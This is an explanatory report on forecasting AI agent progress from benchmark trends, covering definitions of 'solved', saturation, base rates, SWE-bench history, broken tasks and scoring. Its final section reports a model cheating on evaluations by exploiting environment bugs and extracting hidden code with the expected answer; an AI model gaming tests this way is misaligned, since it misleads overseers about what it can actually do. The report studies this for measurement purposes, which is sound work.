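# Forecasting which tasks AI agents will solve in the next year from benchmark trends

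## What counts as an AI agent solving a task

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser and reading the results until it finishes. Researchers compare agents on agent benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. An agent's success rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts, that meet the rule. On many agent benchmarks, the best success rate has risen from near zero to near 100% within a year or two, and forecasters use that record to estimate which kinds of tasks agents will solve next.

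A forecast of which tasks AI agents will solve needs to define "solved" before turning to the data. Two people who expect the same test results can give opposite answers if one uses a looser definition.

### One task from instruction to score

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a made-up coding task in which an agent must fix a flaw that lets people log in to a website with an empty password field. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness, which is software that passes it the instruction, gives it tools and memory, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The agent uses the harness to open the files that handle logins, edit one, run the project's tests, read the failures and edit again. It stops when it declares the job finished or reaches its limit on time or text.

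Two tests then grade the work. One tries to log in with an empty password and the other with no password, and the site has to reject both. Anthropic's example adds more graders for illustration, including a check that the security log recorded a blocked login and a second language model that judges the quality of the code. The agent's closing message doesn't count, so if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks the database for the reservation.

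Real benchmark tasks are much larger. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks taken from bug reports and feature requests on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. On average, the report is 195 words long, the code it refers to has about 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, and the human programmer's fix changed 33 lines. To score an attempt, a program applies the proposed change and runs the task's tests, about 121 on average. About nine of these failed before the human fix and passed after it, and most of the rest check that nothing else has broken. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved.

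That score depends on both the model and the harness. The models that Jimenez and colleagues tested in 2023 were not yet agents, because a search program picked out files by matching words and the model then wrote its change in one go. At one common setting, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the tasks. Claude 2, the best model, resolved 1.96% of tasks with the search program and 4.8% when the researchers gave it the right files. Harnesses are far better now, but they still affect scores. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports two scores for the same model on SWE-sweep, another coding benchmark. The model scored 12.8% in a harness called mini-SWE and 39.0% in Google's own Antigravity. For a forecaster, whether this model can solve a third of SWE-sweep therefore depends on the harness.

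### Choosing the rule

The most obvious choice in defining "solved" is the required success rate. A 50% threshold is a good marker for when an ability arrives. It is also easier to date, because scores that follow an S-shaped curve rise fastest around the halfway point. But few people would hand over work to a system that fails half the time. An 80% threshold is closer to what a user would want, though still lenient. In a January note on the limits of its own methods, METR (2026), a research group in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do, pointed out that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, because failures are costly or hard to spot. Hardly any benchmark could support a 98% threshold, however. According to the note, measuring a 99% success rate requires roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than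 1% of them faulty.

Matching the human score is an alternative that works for some benchmarks, but it depends on which humans are measured. METR timed skilled professionals and acknowledges in its note that top engineers would be faster. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports that human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured. The strictest option is to require the ceiling, the highest score a correct agent could get. Broken tasks can hold the ceiling below 100%. For example, OpenAI reviewed coding benchmarks and found that tests written for one particular code change sometimes reject other correct changes.

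Whether an agent counts as solving a task also depends on how many attempts it gets and how many must succeed. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and every time with probability p^k. For p = 75% and three tries, these probabilities are 98% and 42%. Real attempts are less independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra tries would have helped only on the mixed tasks. Counting the best of several attempts is fair when an easy check can identify a successful one, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Without such a check, the user has to accept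 whichever attempt the agent returns.

Partial credit can show researchers progress while the rate of full completion is still zero, but it overstates what agents can do when used in a forecast. For example, a login page that rejects empty passwords but accepts missing ones passes half of its tests, even though anyone can log in.

Forecasters also have to decide which systems count. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes two products that run on the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, and when its safeguards block a high-risk cybersecurity or biology request, an earlier Opus model answers instead. Mythos 5.2 has no such blocks, and Anthropic limits it to organisations it has vetted. Fable's score on a security benchmark can therefore partly reflect an older model. Anyone worried about what the most capable system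 could do needs to count Mythos and unreleased models too. The advantage of counting only public releases is that outsiders can rerun the test.

When people define what counts as solving a task, they most often leave out how much the agent may spend. Mediasat reports that an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 direct more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a prototype operating system. A natural cap would be the price of hiring a human for the same task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks. At that rate, the cap for an eight-hour task would be about $400. Prices fall fast enough that, over a year, a cap would probably delay when most tasks count as solved rather than change whether they do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims a score 5.2 points above the earlier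 GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

An invented set of ten tasks shows how much hangs on all this. One agent tries each task three times.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Checks passed on attempt 1 | Cost of attempt 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 (each) | pass | pass | pass | 10 of 10 | $40 |
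| 5 | pass | pass | fail | 10 of 10 | $300 |
| 6 | pass | fail | pass | 10 of 10 | $300 |
| 7 | fail | pass | pass | 9 of 10 | $40 |
| 8 | fail | fail | pass | 8 of 10 | $40 |
| 9 | fail | fail | fail | 8 of 10 | $40 |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | 5 of 10 | $40 |

The same thirty runs give these results:

| Rule | Score | Solved if the bar is half? | Solved if the bar is 80%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
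| Full completion, first attempt | 60% | yes | no |
| Full completion in at least one of three attempts | 80% | yes | yes |
| Full completion in all three attempts | 40% | no | no |
| Partial credit, first attempt | 90% | yes | yes |
| Full completion, first attempt, at most $100 | 40% | no | no |

Suppose skilled people complete seven of the ten tasks with one try at each. The agent then scores below them on its first attempts and above them on its best of three, but in the second comparison it gets three tries at each task and they get one.

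A forecast that someone might act on should use a rule that is strict about what the user gets and relaxed about cost. A kind of task will count as solved if, by 31 December 2027, a publicly released model, in any harness, fully completes at least 80% of the tasks in a sound benchmark of that kind, with one attempt at each and no cap on cost. A benchmark is sound if its tasks resemble the work they stand for and its scoring accepts correct solutions. If some tasks are broken, the 80% applies to the ones a correct agent could pass. The invented agent, which scores six out of ten, hasn't solved its kind of task yet.

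### Saturated, solved, automated

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the highest attainable score that it no longer separates the best models. The standard example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects. Lee traces its best scores from 43.9% in 2020 to 90.2% in 2025. That left little room for improvement, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and no model can legitimately score much above 93%.

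Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement. They take the scores of the top five models, s₁ down to s₅, and ask whether the gap between first and fifth is larger than chance would produce. For a benchmark of n tasks the standard error of the gap is roughly

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

where √n stands in for n so that very large benchmarks don't look artificially precise. Dividing the gap by SE gives R, and the saturation index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks into noise. Take 400 tasks, with the first model at 92% and the fifth at 88%. R is about 0.42 and the index 0.84, which the researchers class as high. Now put the same two models at 32% and 28%. The index goes up, to 0.93, although nobody would call those tasks finished. Akhtar and colleagues are aware of this and have a separate word, stagnation, for top models that bunch together well short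 of the ceiling. Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied showed saturation. Anyone using such a figure in a forecast has to look at the level of the scores as well as the index.

A kind of task can be solved before its benchmark is saturated, and a saturated benchmark doesn't always mean that the kind of task is solved. If the best models score 82% and 95%, the benchmark still separates them, but both have cleared the bar. A saturated benchmark is evidence that a kind of task is solved only if passing the tests amounts to doing the work. METR (2026) checked this in March for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened, by asking maintainers of the software projects whether they would accept agents' changes. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed all the tests. At that rate, a score of 80% would mean acceptable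 work on about 40% of the tasks. METR doesn't present the gap as a fundamental limit, since the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the size of the gap for current agents is unknown.

The claim that a job is automated is stronger still, and people often base it on the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled human eight hours, however quickly the agent works.

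METR warns against equating an eight-hour time horizon with a working day. Its tasks are mostly software work and come with everything needed to do them, so they resemble what a new hire or freelancer could finish in eight hours without an established employee's background knowledge. Most jobs also involve working with other people and toward goals that no computer can score. METR added in a January note that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

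### The models at the start

The forecast begins in December 2026 with the models available that month. OpenAI's strongest model is GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic has Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which was released on 9 November. The public-release rule excludes Fable's restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. Anthropic still recommends Opus for daily use, although TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that the company says Fable is more accurate on almost every benchmark. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, its model for the hardest projects, on 28 October, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, replacing Gemini 4 Argon after only about seven weeks.

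The leading models have similar scores. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* lists results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard: 61 for Neon, 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model. OpenAI claims that Astra scores 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. Users' preferences don't always match the rankings. In early December, the newsletter writer thezvi called Astra the latest frontier model but complained that it had become less useful in many ways, and kept doing most of his work with Opus 5.5. Because the leaders are so close, the starting point for forecasting any kind of task is the best score that any company's released model has reached on it.

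## How quickly earlier agent benchmarks were solved

The simplest forecast for a current benchmark is that agents will solve it about as quickly as they solved earlier ones. If agents reached 80% on most earlier benchmarks within two years of launch, a reasonable first guess, before looking at the tasks, is that they will do the same on the next one. This guess uses what forecasters call the base rate, which is how often something happened in similar past cases and how long it took.

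A base rate is fair only if the forecaster picks the past cases before looking at how they turned out. This section uses eleven well-known agent benchmarks from 2023 to 2025, including SWE-bench and its screened subset, SWE-bench Verified. The first version of Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they do by typing commands to a computer. WebArena tests them on operating websites, OSWorld on operating a desktop computer, and BrowseComp on locating hard-to-find facts on the web. GAIA contains questions for a general-purpose assistant, tau-bench simulates customer service, and TheAgentCompany simulates office work. MLE-bench consists of old machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle, and PaperBench tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research.

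### Time from launch to 50% and 80%

The table below gives timings for five of the eleven benchmarks and counts only models the public can use. R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, collected the June 2026 scores from the AI companies' own documents. The figure for the full SWE-bench set comes from *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the official leaderboard as it stood on 30 July 2026.

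| Benchmark | Launch | 50% passed | 80% passed | Best score by mid-2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, full set | October 2023 | by the end of 2025 (at most 26 months) | not on the official leaderboard | 52.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | late 2024 (about 4 months) | between August 2025 and February 2026 (12 to 18 months) | 95.0% |
| BrowseComp | April 2025 | by June 2026 (at most 14 months) | by June 2026 (at most 14 months) | 88.5%, with several agents working together |
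| OSWorld | April 2024 | by June 2026 (at most 26 months) | by June 2026 (at most 26 months) | 85.0%, on the revised OSWorld-Verified |
| Terminal-Bench | May 2025 | by June 2026 (at most 13 months) | by June 2026 (at most 13 months) | 84.3%, on version 2.1 |

If each benchmark took the longest time that fits its entry, the median is 14 months to 50% and 18 months to 80%, so the true medians are probably shorter. Four of the five benchmarks reached 80%, but two of those did so in revised versions, and counting them assumes that the new tasks are no easier than the old. The 80% median includes the full SWE-bench set, which hasn't reached 80%, because leaving out the one failure would lower the median to 16 months.

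The share of benchmarks that have reached 80% is between four out of eleven, if none of the other six has, and ten out of eleven, if all six have. If only four have, there is no median time to 80%, because more than half the list has not reached it. GAIA, TheAgentCompany and PaperBench count as unknowns here, but there is some evidence on the remaining three.

In late 2026, the top models still had room to improve on MLE-bench. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) rescored the results of 27 models on 74 of its contests and found that the medals won still split the top ten models into four statistically distinct groups. On tau-bench, the room left varies by type of customer service. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates how much room a benchmark has left, with higher numbers meaning more, and gives the airline tasks 0.48 and the telecom tasks,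 which were added in the second version, 0.11. Telecom support follows set procedures that models can learn, while airline bookings and refunds involve several rules that constrain one another.

A score of 80% can be the wrong threshold for calling a benchmark solved, as WebArena shows. In one task described in *WebArena* (2023), an agent must find the art museums in Pittsburgh on Wikipedia, plan a route between them on a map and write the route into a file on a code-hosting site. *WebATLAS* (2025) reports that humans completed 78% of the tasks because many are impossible. If every task that people failed is impossible, an agent that completed 80% of the possible tasks would score about 62% overall.

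Judgements about which benchmarks will last can also turn out to be wrong. In February 2026, *Benchmark Health Index* credited BrowseComp's design, which forces creative searches over many steps, with preventing premature saturation. Four months later, all four models with a published single-agent score were above 84%, including GPT-5.5 at 84.4%.

### The SWE-bench series

SWE-bench is the best case for following a benchmark from its first scores to its last useful ones.

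| Date | Test set | Score | System |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | full | 1.96% | Claude 2 with a search program |
| Spring 2024 | full | about 12.5% | SWE-agent, an early agent harness |
| August 2024 | full | 20% | top of the leaderboard |
| August 2024 | Verified | 33.2% | GPT-4o |
| Late 2024 | Verified | above 50% | best systems |
| August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% | GPT-5 |
| February 2026 | Verified | 80.9% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
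| June 2026 | Verified | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5 |

The SWE-agent and late-2024 figures come from *The End of Code Review* (2026), and the two August 2024 scores come from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). A single line through the whole table would be misleading because the test changed in August 2024. GPT-4o scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified, so a chart that joins the two would show its score doubling with no improvement in the model.

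To build Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them reported a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, mostly because the tests might reject correct solutions or the description left out too much. Agents scored higher on the remaining tasks partly because those tasks were easier, but OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the removed tasks were impossible. OpenAI admits that the filter was probably too strict. Still, if even a third of the tasks it would remove from the full set are impossible, no agent can score above about 77% on that set, so failure to reach 80% is weak evidence about agents' abilities.

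The later scores have smaller breaks. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that GPT-5's result covered 477 of the 500 tasks. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been 71.5% instead of 74.9%. The lower score wouldn't change either crossing date in the first table, but the 3.4-point difference is more than half of the next six months' gain.

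That gain was only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and in February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting the benchmark. Its audit had found signs that models had seen some of the answers in training, as well as faulty tests and other flaws that made about 82 of the 500 tasks extremely hard or impossible to pass. An agent that solved everything else would score about 84%, so scores are easy to interpret only up to around 80%. Fable's 95% could reflect better programming, better guesses about what the tests require, or memory of the answers, and the score alone isn't enough to tell these apart.

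Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* overstates the effect of leaked answers. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, the successor that OpenAI recommended, and concludes that half of the apparent skill was leaked answers. But Pro was designed to have longer and more realistic tasks, so some of the gap must come from difficulty.

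Liu and colleagues found the two leading entries on the official leaderboard tied at 396 of 500 tasks, or 79.2%, in July 2026. All the leaderboard's entries dated from 2023 to 2025 because companies were by then publishing scores for their newer models elsewhere. A forecaster who treated the leaderboard as current would have started 16 points too low.

### Flat start, fast middle, slow end

Benchmark scores plotted as percentages tend to follow a stretched S-curve. They stay near zero for a while, rise quickly through the middle, and then rise slowly towards the top. This shape is partly due to the percentage scale, because going from 2% to 4% doubles the number of tasks an agent can do but barely shows on a chart.

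Log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a success rate p, correct for this. On that scale, raising successes from 10% to 20% counts exactly as much as cutting failures from 20% to 10%. Here is the SWE-bench series measured both ways:

| Period | Test set | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds | Log-odds per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 to August 2024 | full | 18.0 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
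| August 2024 to August 2025 | Verified | 41.7 | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | Verified | 6.0 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| February to June 2026 | Verified | 14.1 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

Scores rose faster in the early period that looked flat than in the middle period that looked fast. Progress then slowed on both scales, but only for six months, and leaked answers may have contributed to the burst that followed. Anyone who fitted a curve in February 2026 and concluded that scores would level off in the low 80s would have been wrong by June, even with good reasons to expect a ceiling there.

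A score can also stay near zero because the pass mark is too high to register progress. Dong and colleagues showed this by applying different pass marks to existing results from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. When a model had to match the contest winner, 89% of the 46 models released by the end of 2025 failed every task. That share fell to 9% when a model only had to match the median human contestant. At that lower mark, five models in the whole collection passed 39 of the 40 tasks.

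The top agents mostly fail the same hard tasks. Among the ten best entries on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Liu and colleagues found 285 tasks that all ten solved and 51 that none did. Before any of these agents existed, human reviewers had estimated how long each fix would take. Of the 285 solved tasks, they put 49% at under 15 minutes and none at over four hours. Of the 51 unsolved tasks, they put 14% at under 15 minutes and 33% at over an hour. The unsolved tasks are therefore harder on average, which is why scores rise slowly near the top. The quick fixes that all ten agents failed are also good candidates for faulty tests.

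Older benchmarks followed the S-shape less often than the famous examples suggest. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) sorted 1,079 histories of best scores, from 654 benchmarks in language and computer vision, by shape. About 43% grew more or less steadily, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stayed flat until a sudden jump. These benchmarks tested models rather than agents, but the sudden jumps are a reason not to treat a year without progress as proof that a task is out of reach. Ott and colleagues also point out that a curve may level off because researchers have hit the benchmark's ceiling, run out of ideas or lost interest.

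### What started the fast middle

Some of the early gains on SWE-bench came from the harness, which is clearest when the model is held fixed. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based harness to 28.3% with one called CodeR. Liu and colleagues found a similar spread on Verified, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 tasks in the weakest of nine harnesses and 317 in the strongest, a difference of about 30 percentage points. The difference can't all be attributed to the harness, because the teams behind the strongest entries may also have worked harder on everything else. One team entered the same model under the same harness name three times, and its count of solved tasks rose from 198 to 314.

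Better models later made elaborate harnesses less necessary. In July 2025, SWE-bench's developers reported 65% on Verified with a 100-line harness. A harness can produce a quick jump when a model lacks the tools to use abilities it already has, but such gains are hard to repeat once the tools are good.

The arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, explains more of the speed since late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures of AI ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three measures, including METR's time horizon, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI is fairly sure that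 progress sped up but less sure why. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, and companies changed other things in the same few months, such as how much computing power a model may use per answer.

One of those other changes was heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks successfully. Coding tasks suit this training because the reward can be based on automated tests. In May 2025, SWE-bench's developers released SWE-smith, a tool to help people train models for software engineering. Epoch's analysis gives this explanation some support. The measure that didn't speed up was WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems that allows five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. This evidence is weak because Epoch had only about a year of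 WeirdML scores from before reasoning models.

Before applying the base rate, a forecaster can check whether companies are able to generate thousands of tasks similar to the benchmark's and have a computer mark the attempts. If so, the benchmark is a good candidate for a fast rise through the middle of its score range. Otherwise, its scores may still rise as models improve in general, but SWE-bench is a poor guide to how fast.

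### Why the solved benchmarks are a biased sample

Benchmark designers choose tasks with current models in mind. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and considers a benchmark dead if they already score 80%. That range selects tasks that models can only just begin to do, which are likely to be among the next solved. Much harder work, such as running a company for a year, rarely becomes a benchmark because every model would fail and the scores couldn't be used to compare them. The short times in the first table are therefore typical of tasks chosen for benchmarks, which are a small part of all the work people do. Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, suggests choosing tasks so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. If designers follow his suggestion, scores on future benchmarks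 will stay near zero for longer than they did on past ones.

Popularity adds another bias. Companies like to publish scores that have gone up, and a benchmark that appears in many announcements attracts more work. Ott and colleagues studied 3,765 benchmarks, and only 51% had results from three or more dates. Their analysis of curve shapes, which needed at least five record scores spread over a year, covered 17% of them. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined.

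Suppose, for example, that researchers launch 100 benchmarks and half of them drop out of use. Of the 50 that survive, 40 reach a score of 80% within two years. Of the 50 abandoned, only 10 would have reached that score in the same time if testing had continued. Counting only the survivors gives a base rate of 80%, while the rate for all 100 is 50%.

Even the most careful recent survey covers mostly popular benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by AI developers and kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had an up-to-date leaderboard. They then added others, for a total of 60. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were highly saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but the trend with age was too weak to rule out chance. After they adjusted for age, neither citations nor appearances in company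 reports clearly predicted saturation. This is weak evidence against popularity as a cause, since nearly every benchmark in the sample was already popular. The researchers warn that widely adopted benchmarks may be overrepresented.

Benchmarks also disappear because agents have solved them. This pushes the bias the other way, because a list that leaves out their successors misses some of the fastest gains. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards, the documents that companies publish with their main models, and found that only a third of the agent results in a typical card could be compared with those in the company's previous card. For the rest, the benchmark, its version, the selection of tasks or the harness had changed. Dong and colleagues date the last such card with a SWE-bench Verified score to April 2026, although R&D World's table includes scores from Anthropic's June card. Developers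 were moving to SWE-bench Pro, on which OpenAI reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The most important bias when forecasting which kinds of task agents will solve is in what benchmarks can measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay about METR's time-horizon study, argues that benchmarks almost always test what is easy to test, and that progress on one is weak evidence of progress on another. In 2013, a chart of speech-recognition scores might have helped to predict speech-recognition scores in 2015, but nobody could have used it to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. The essay also cites METR's ratings of how messy its tasks are, on a scale from 0 to 16. The longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas METR estimates that writing a good research paper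 would score between 9 and 15.

An 80% chance of being solved within about two years is therefore a fair starting estimate for a benchmark that a computer can score and that the large AI companies already report. For a benchmark picked at random from all published benchmarks, 50% is easier to defend, though this is a guess. There is no base rate for work that nobody has managed to turn into a benchmark.

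## Checking a benchmark score before projecting it

The base rate gives a first guess, which a forecaster can improve by extending the benchmark's own scores into the next year. Any fault in those scores carries over into the projection, so it helps to check for broken tasks, overly coarse scoring, cheating, leaked answers and changes in the test conditions before fitting a curve.

### Broken tasks

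A broken task can mark correct work as wrong or incorrect work as right. One sign is that strong agents keep failing a task that looks easy. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. One task's tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem but names the function differently fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was missing from the description. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

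The 59.4% amounts to about 82 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had struggled with, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient, because agents pass those. Dong and colleagues rechecked the top 30 agents' results on SWE-bench Verified with stricter tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions.

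In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended five months earlier. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated them under human supervision and found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

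If no agent could pass the broken 30% of tasks, the ceiling would be 70%, but the best model had already scored 80.3%. This is partly because some broken tasks have tests that check too little, which makes them easy to pass. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this group, and the AI agents put 4.1% there. Counting these tasks as passable raises the ceiling to about 75% on the engineers' figures and 77% on the agents'. To reach 80.3%, even a model that passed all of these tasks and every sound one would need a few more points from tasks whose tests or instructions should have made it fail.

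An agent may score above the apparent ceiling because it guessed unstated requirements, because the auditors judged some tasks too harshly, or because it had already seen the answers. OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called edit_only that the description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning mentioned the option and roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. When a score is above the ceiling, a forecaster should therefore find out which broken tasks the agent passed and how.

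The best evidence that a test is too strict is a correct solution that it rejects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied this standard to 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection used to train coding agents. For each suspect test, an AI agent wrote a fix that followed the task description but differed from the original fix in the detail the test was suspected of requiring unnecessarily. The audit confirmed overly strict tests in 1,091 tasks, although language models still had to judge whether the alternative fixes were reasonable.

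Repairing a benchmark can substantially change the forecast. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs changed only the grading files. When the instructions were at fault, the team rewrote them and required an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution to solve the new version from the text alone. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks.

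Agents could do much more of this work than the earlier score of 80.3% suggested. Newer models account for some of the rise in the score, and Dan and colleagues can't rule out that models remember fixes that were public before their training. But the score would stay above the 80% bar unless remembered fixes accounted for nearly 20 points of it.

### Scoring that is too coarse

Even when every task is sound, pass/fail scoring discards information. Dong and colleagues tested how much this matters by rescoring published runs from eight benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, they grouped together those of the top ten agents that the results couldn't reliably tell apart. The first two benchmarks each produced a single group, and OSWorld-Verified produced two. No agent on any of the three was significantly better than the one ranked just below it.

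The top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified were within 3.6 points of each other, but the method can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more. Errors in the tests add to the uncertainty. When Dong and colleagues corrected the scores with the stricter tests, 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs swapped places, about as many as when they deleted the same share of passes at random. A new record that beats the old one by a point, or a few months without a record, is therefore poor evidence of whether progress is continuing.

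Pass/fail scoring also gives no credit for beating the pass mark. Tasks in the other five benchmarks, including ALE-Bench and MLE-bench, produce a number, such as contest points or a program's speed. On ALE-Bench, contest points separated the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues replaced the points with a pass mark set at the median human contestant's level, all ten models fell into one group, even though nearly half of all runs had beaten that level. Credit for runs above the mark separated the models, but partial credit for runs below it did not.

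The graded score that they propose compares a result J with a baseline J_base and a strong reference result J_ref, such as an expert's:

s = min(3, max(0, ln(J / J_base) / ln(J_ref / J_base)))

Suppose an expert makes a program four times as fast. An agent that doubles the program's original speed scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. Scores are capped at 3, and a run with invalid output gets 0. Because the scale is logarithmic, two successive doublings earn the same credit as one fourfold gain. The scale also keeps a few tasks from dominating the average. With a linear score, 5% of ALE-Bench's tasks supplied 79% of the total, compared with 11% on the logarithmic scale.

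Dong and colleagues also ran four models on 13 Terminal-Bench tasks that measure a quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail results. On one task, speeding up a financial calculation, all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9-fold for Opus and 1.3-fold for the other two.

Graded scoring has limited use because most agent benchmarks have nothing to grade. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found none in their samples from SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld-Verified. On MLE-bench, where pass/fail scoring already separated the leading models, the graded score separated them slightly less well. A forecaster can use graded scores to see whether agents are still improving after nearly all of them pass, but still needs pass/fail scores to tell whether they have reached the 80% bar.

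### Cheating during the test

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer.

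METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four doublings. If the time horizon doubled every four months, changing the rule could shift the estimate by about a year and a half of progress. The estimates vary so much partly because they depend heavily on the few longest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or longer, according to METR (2026), and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

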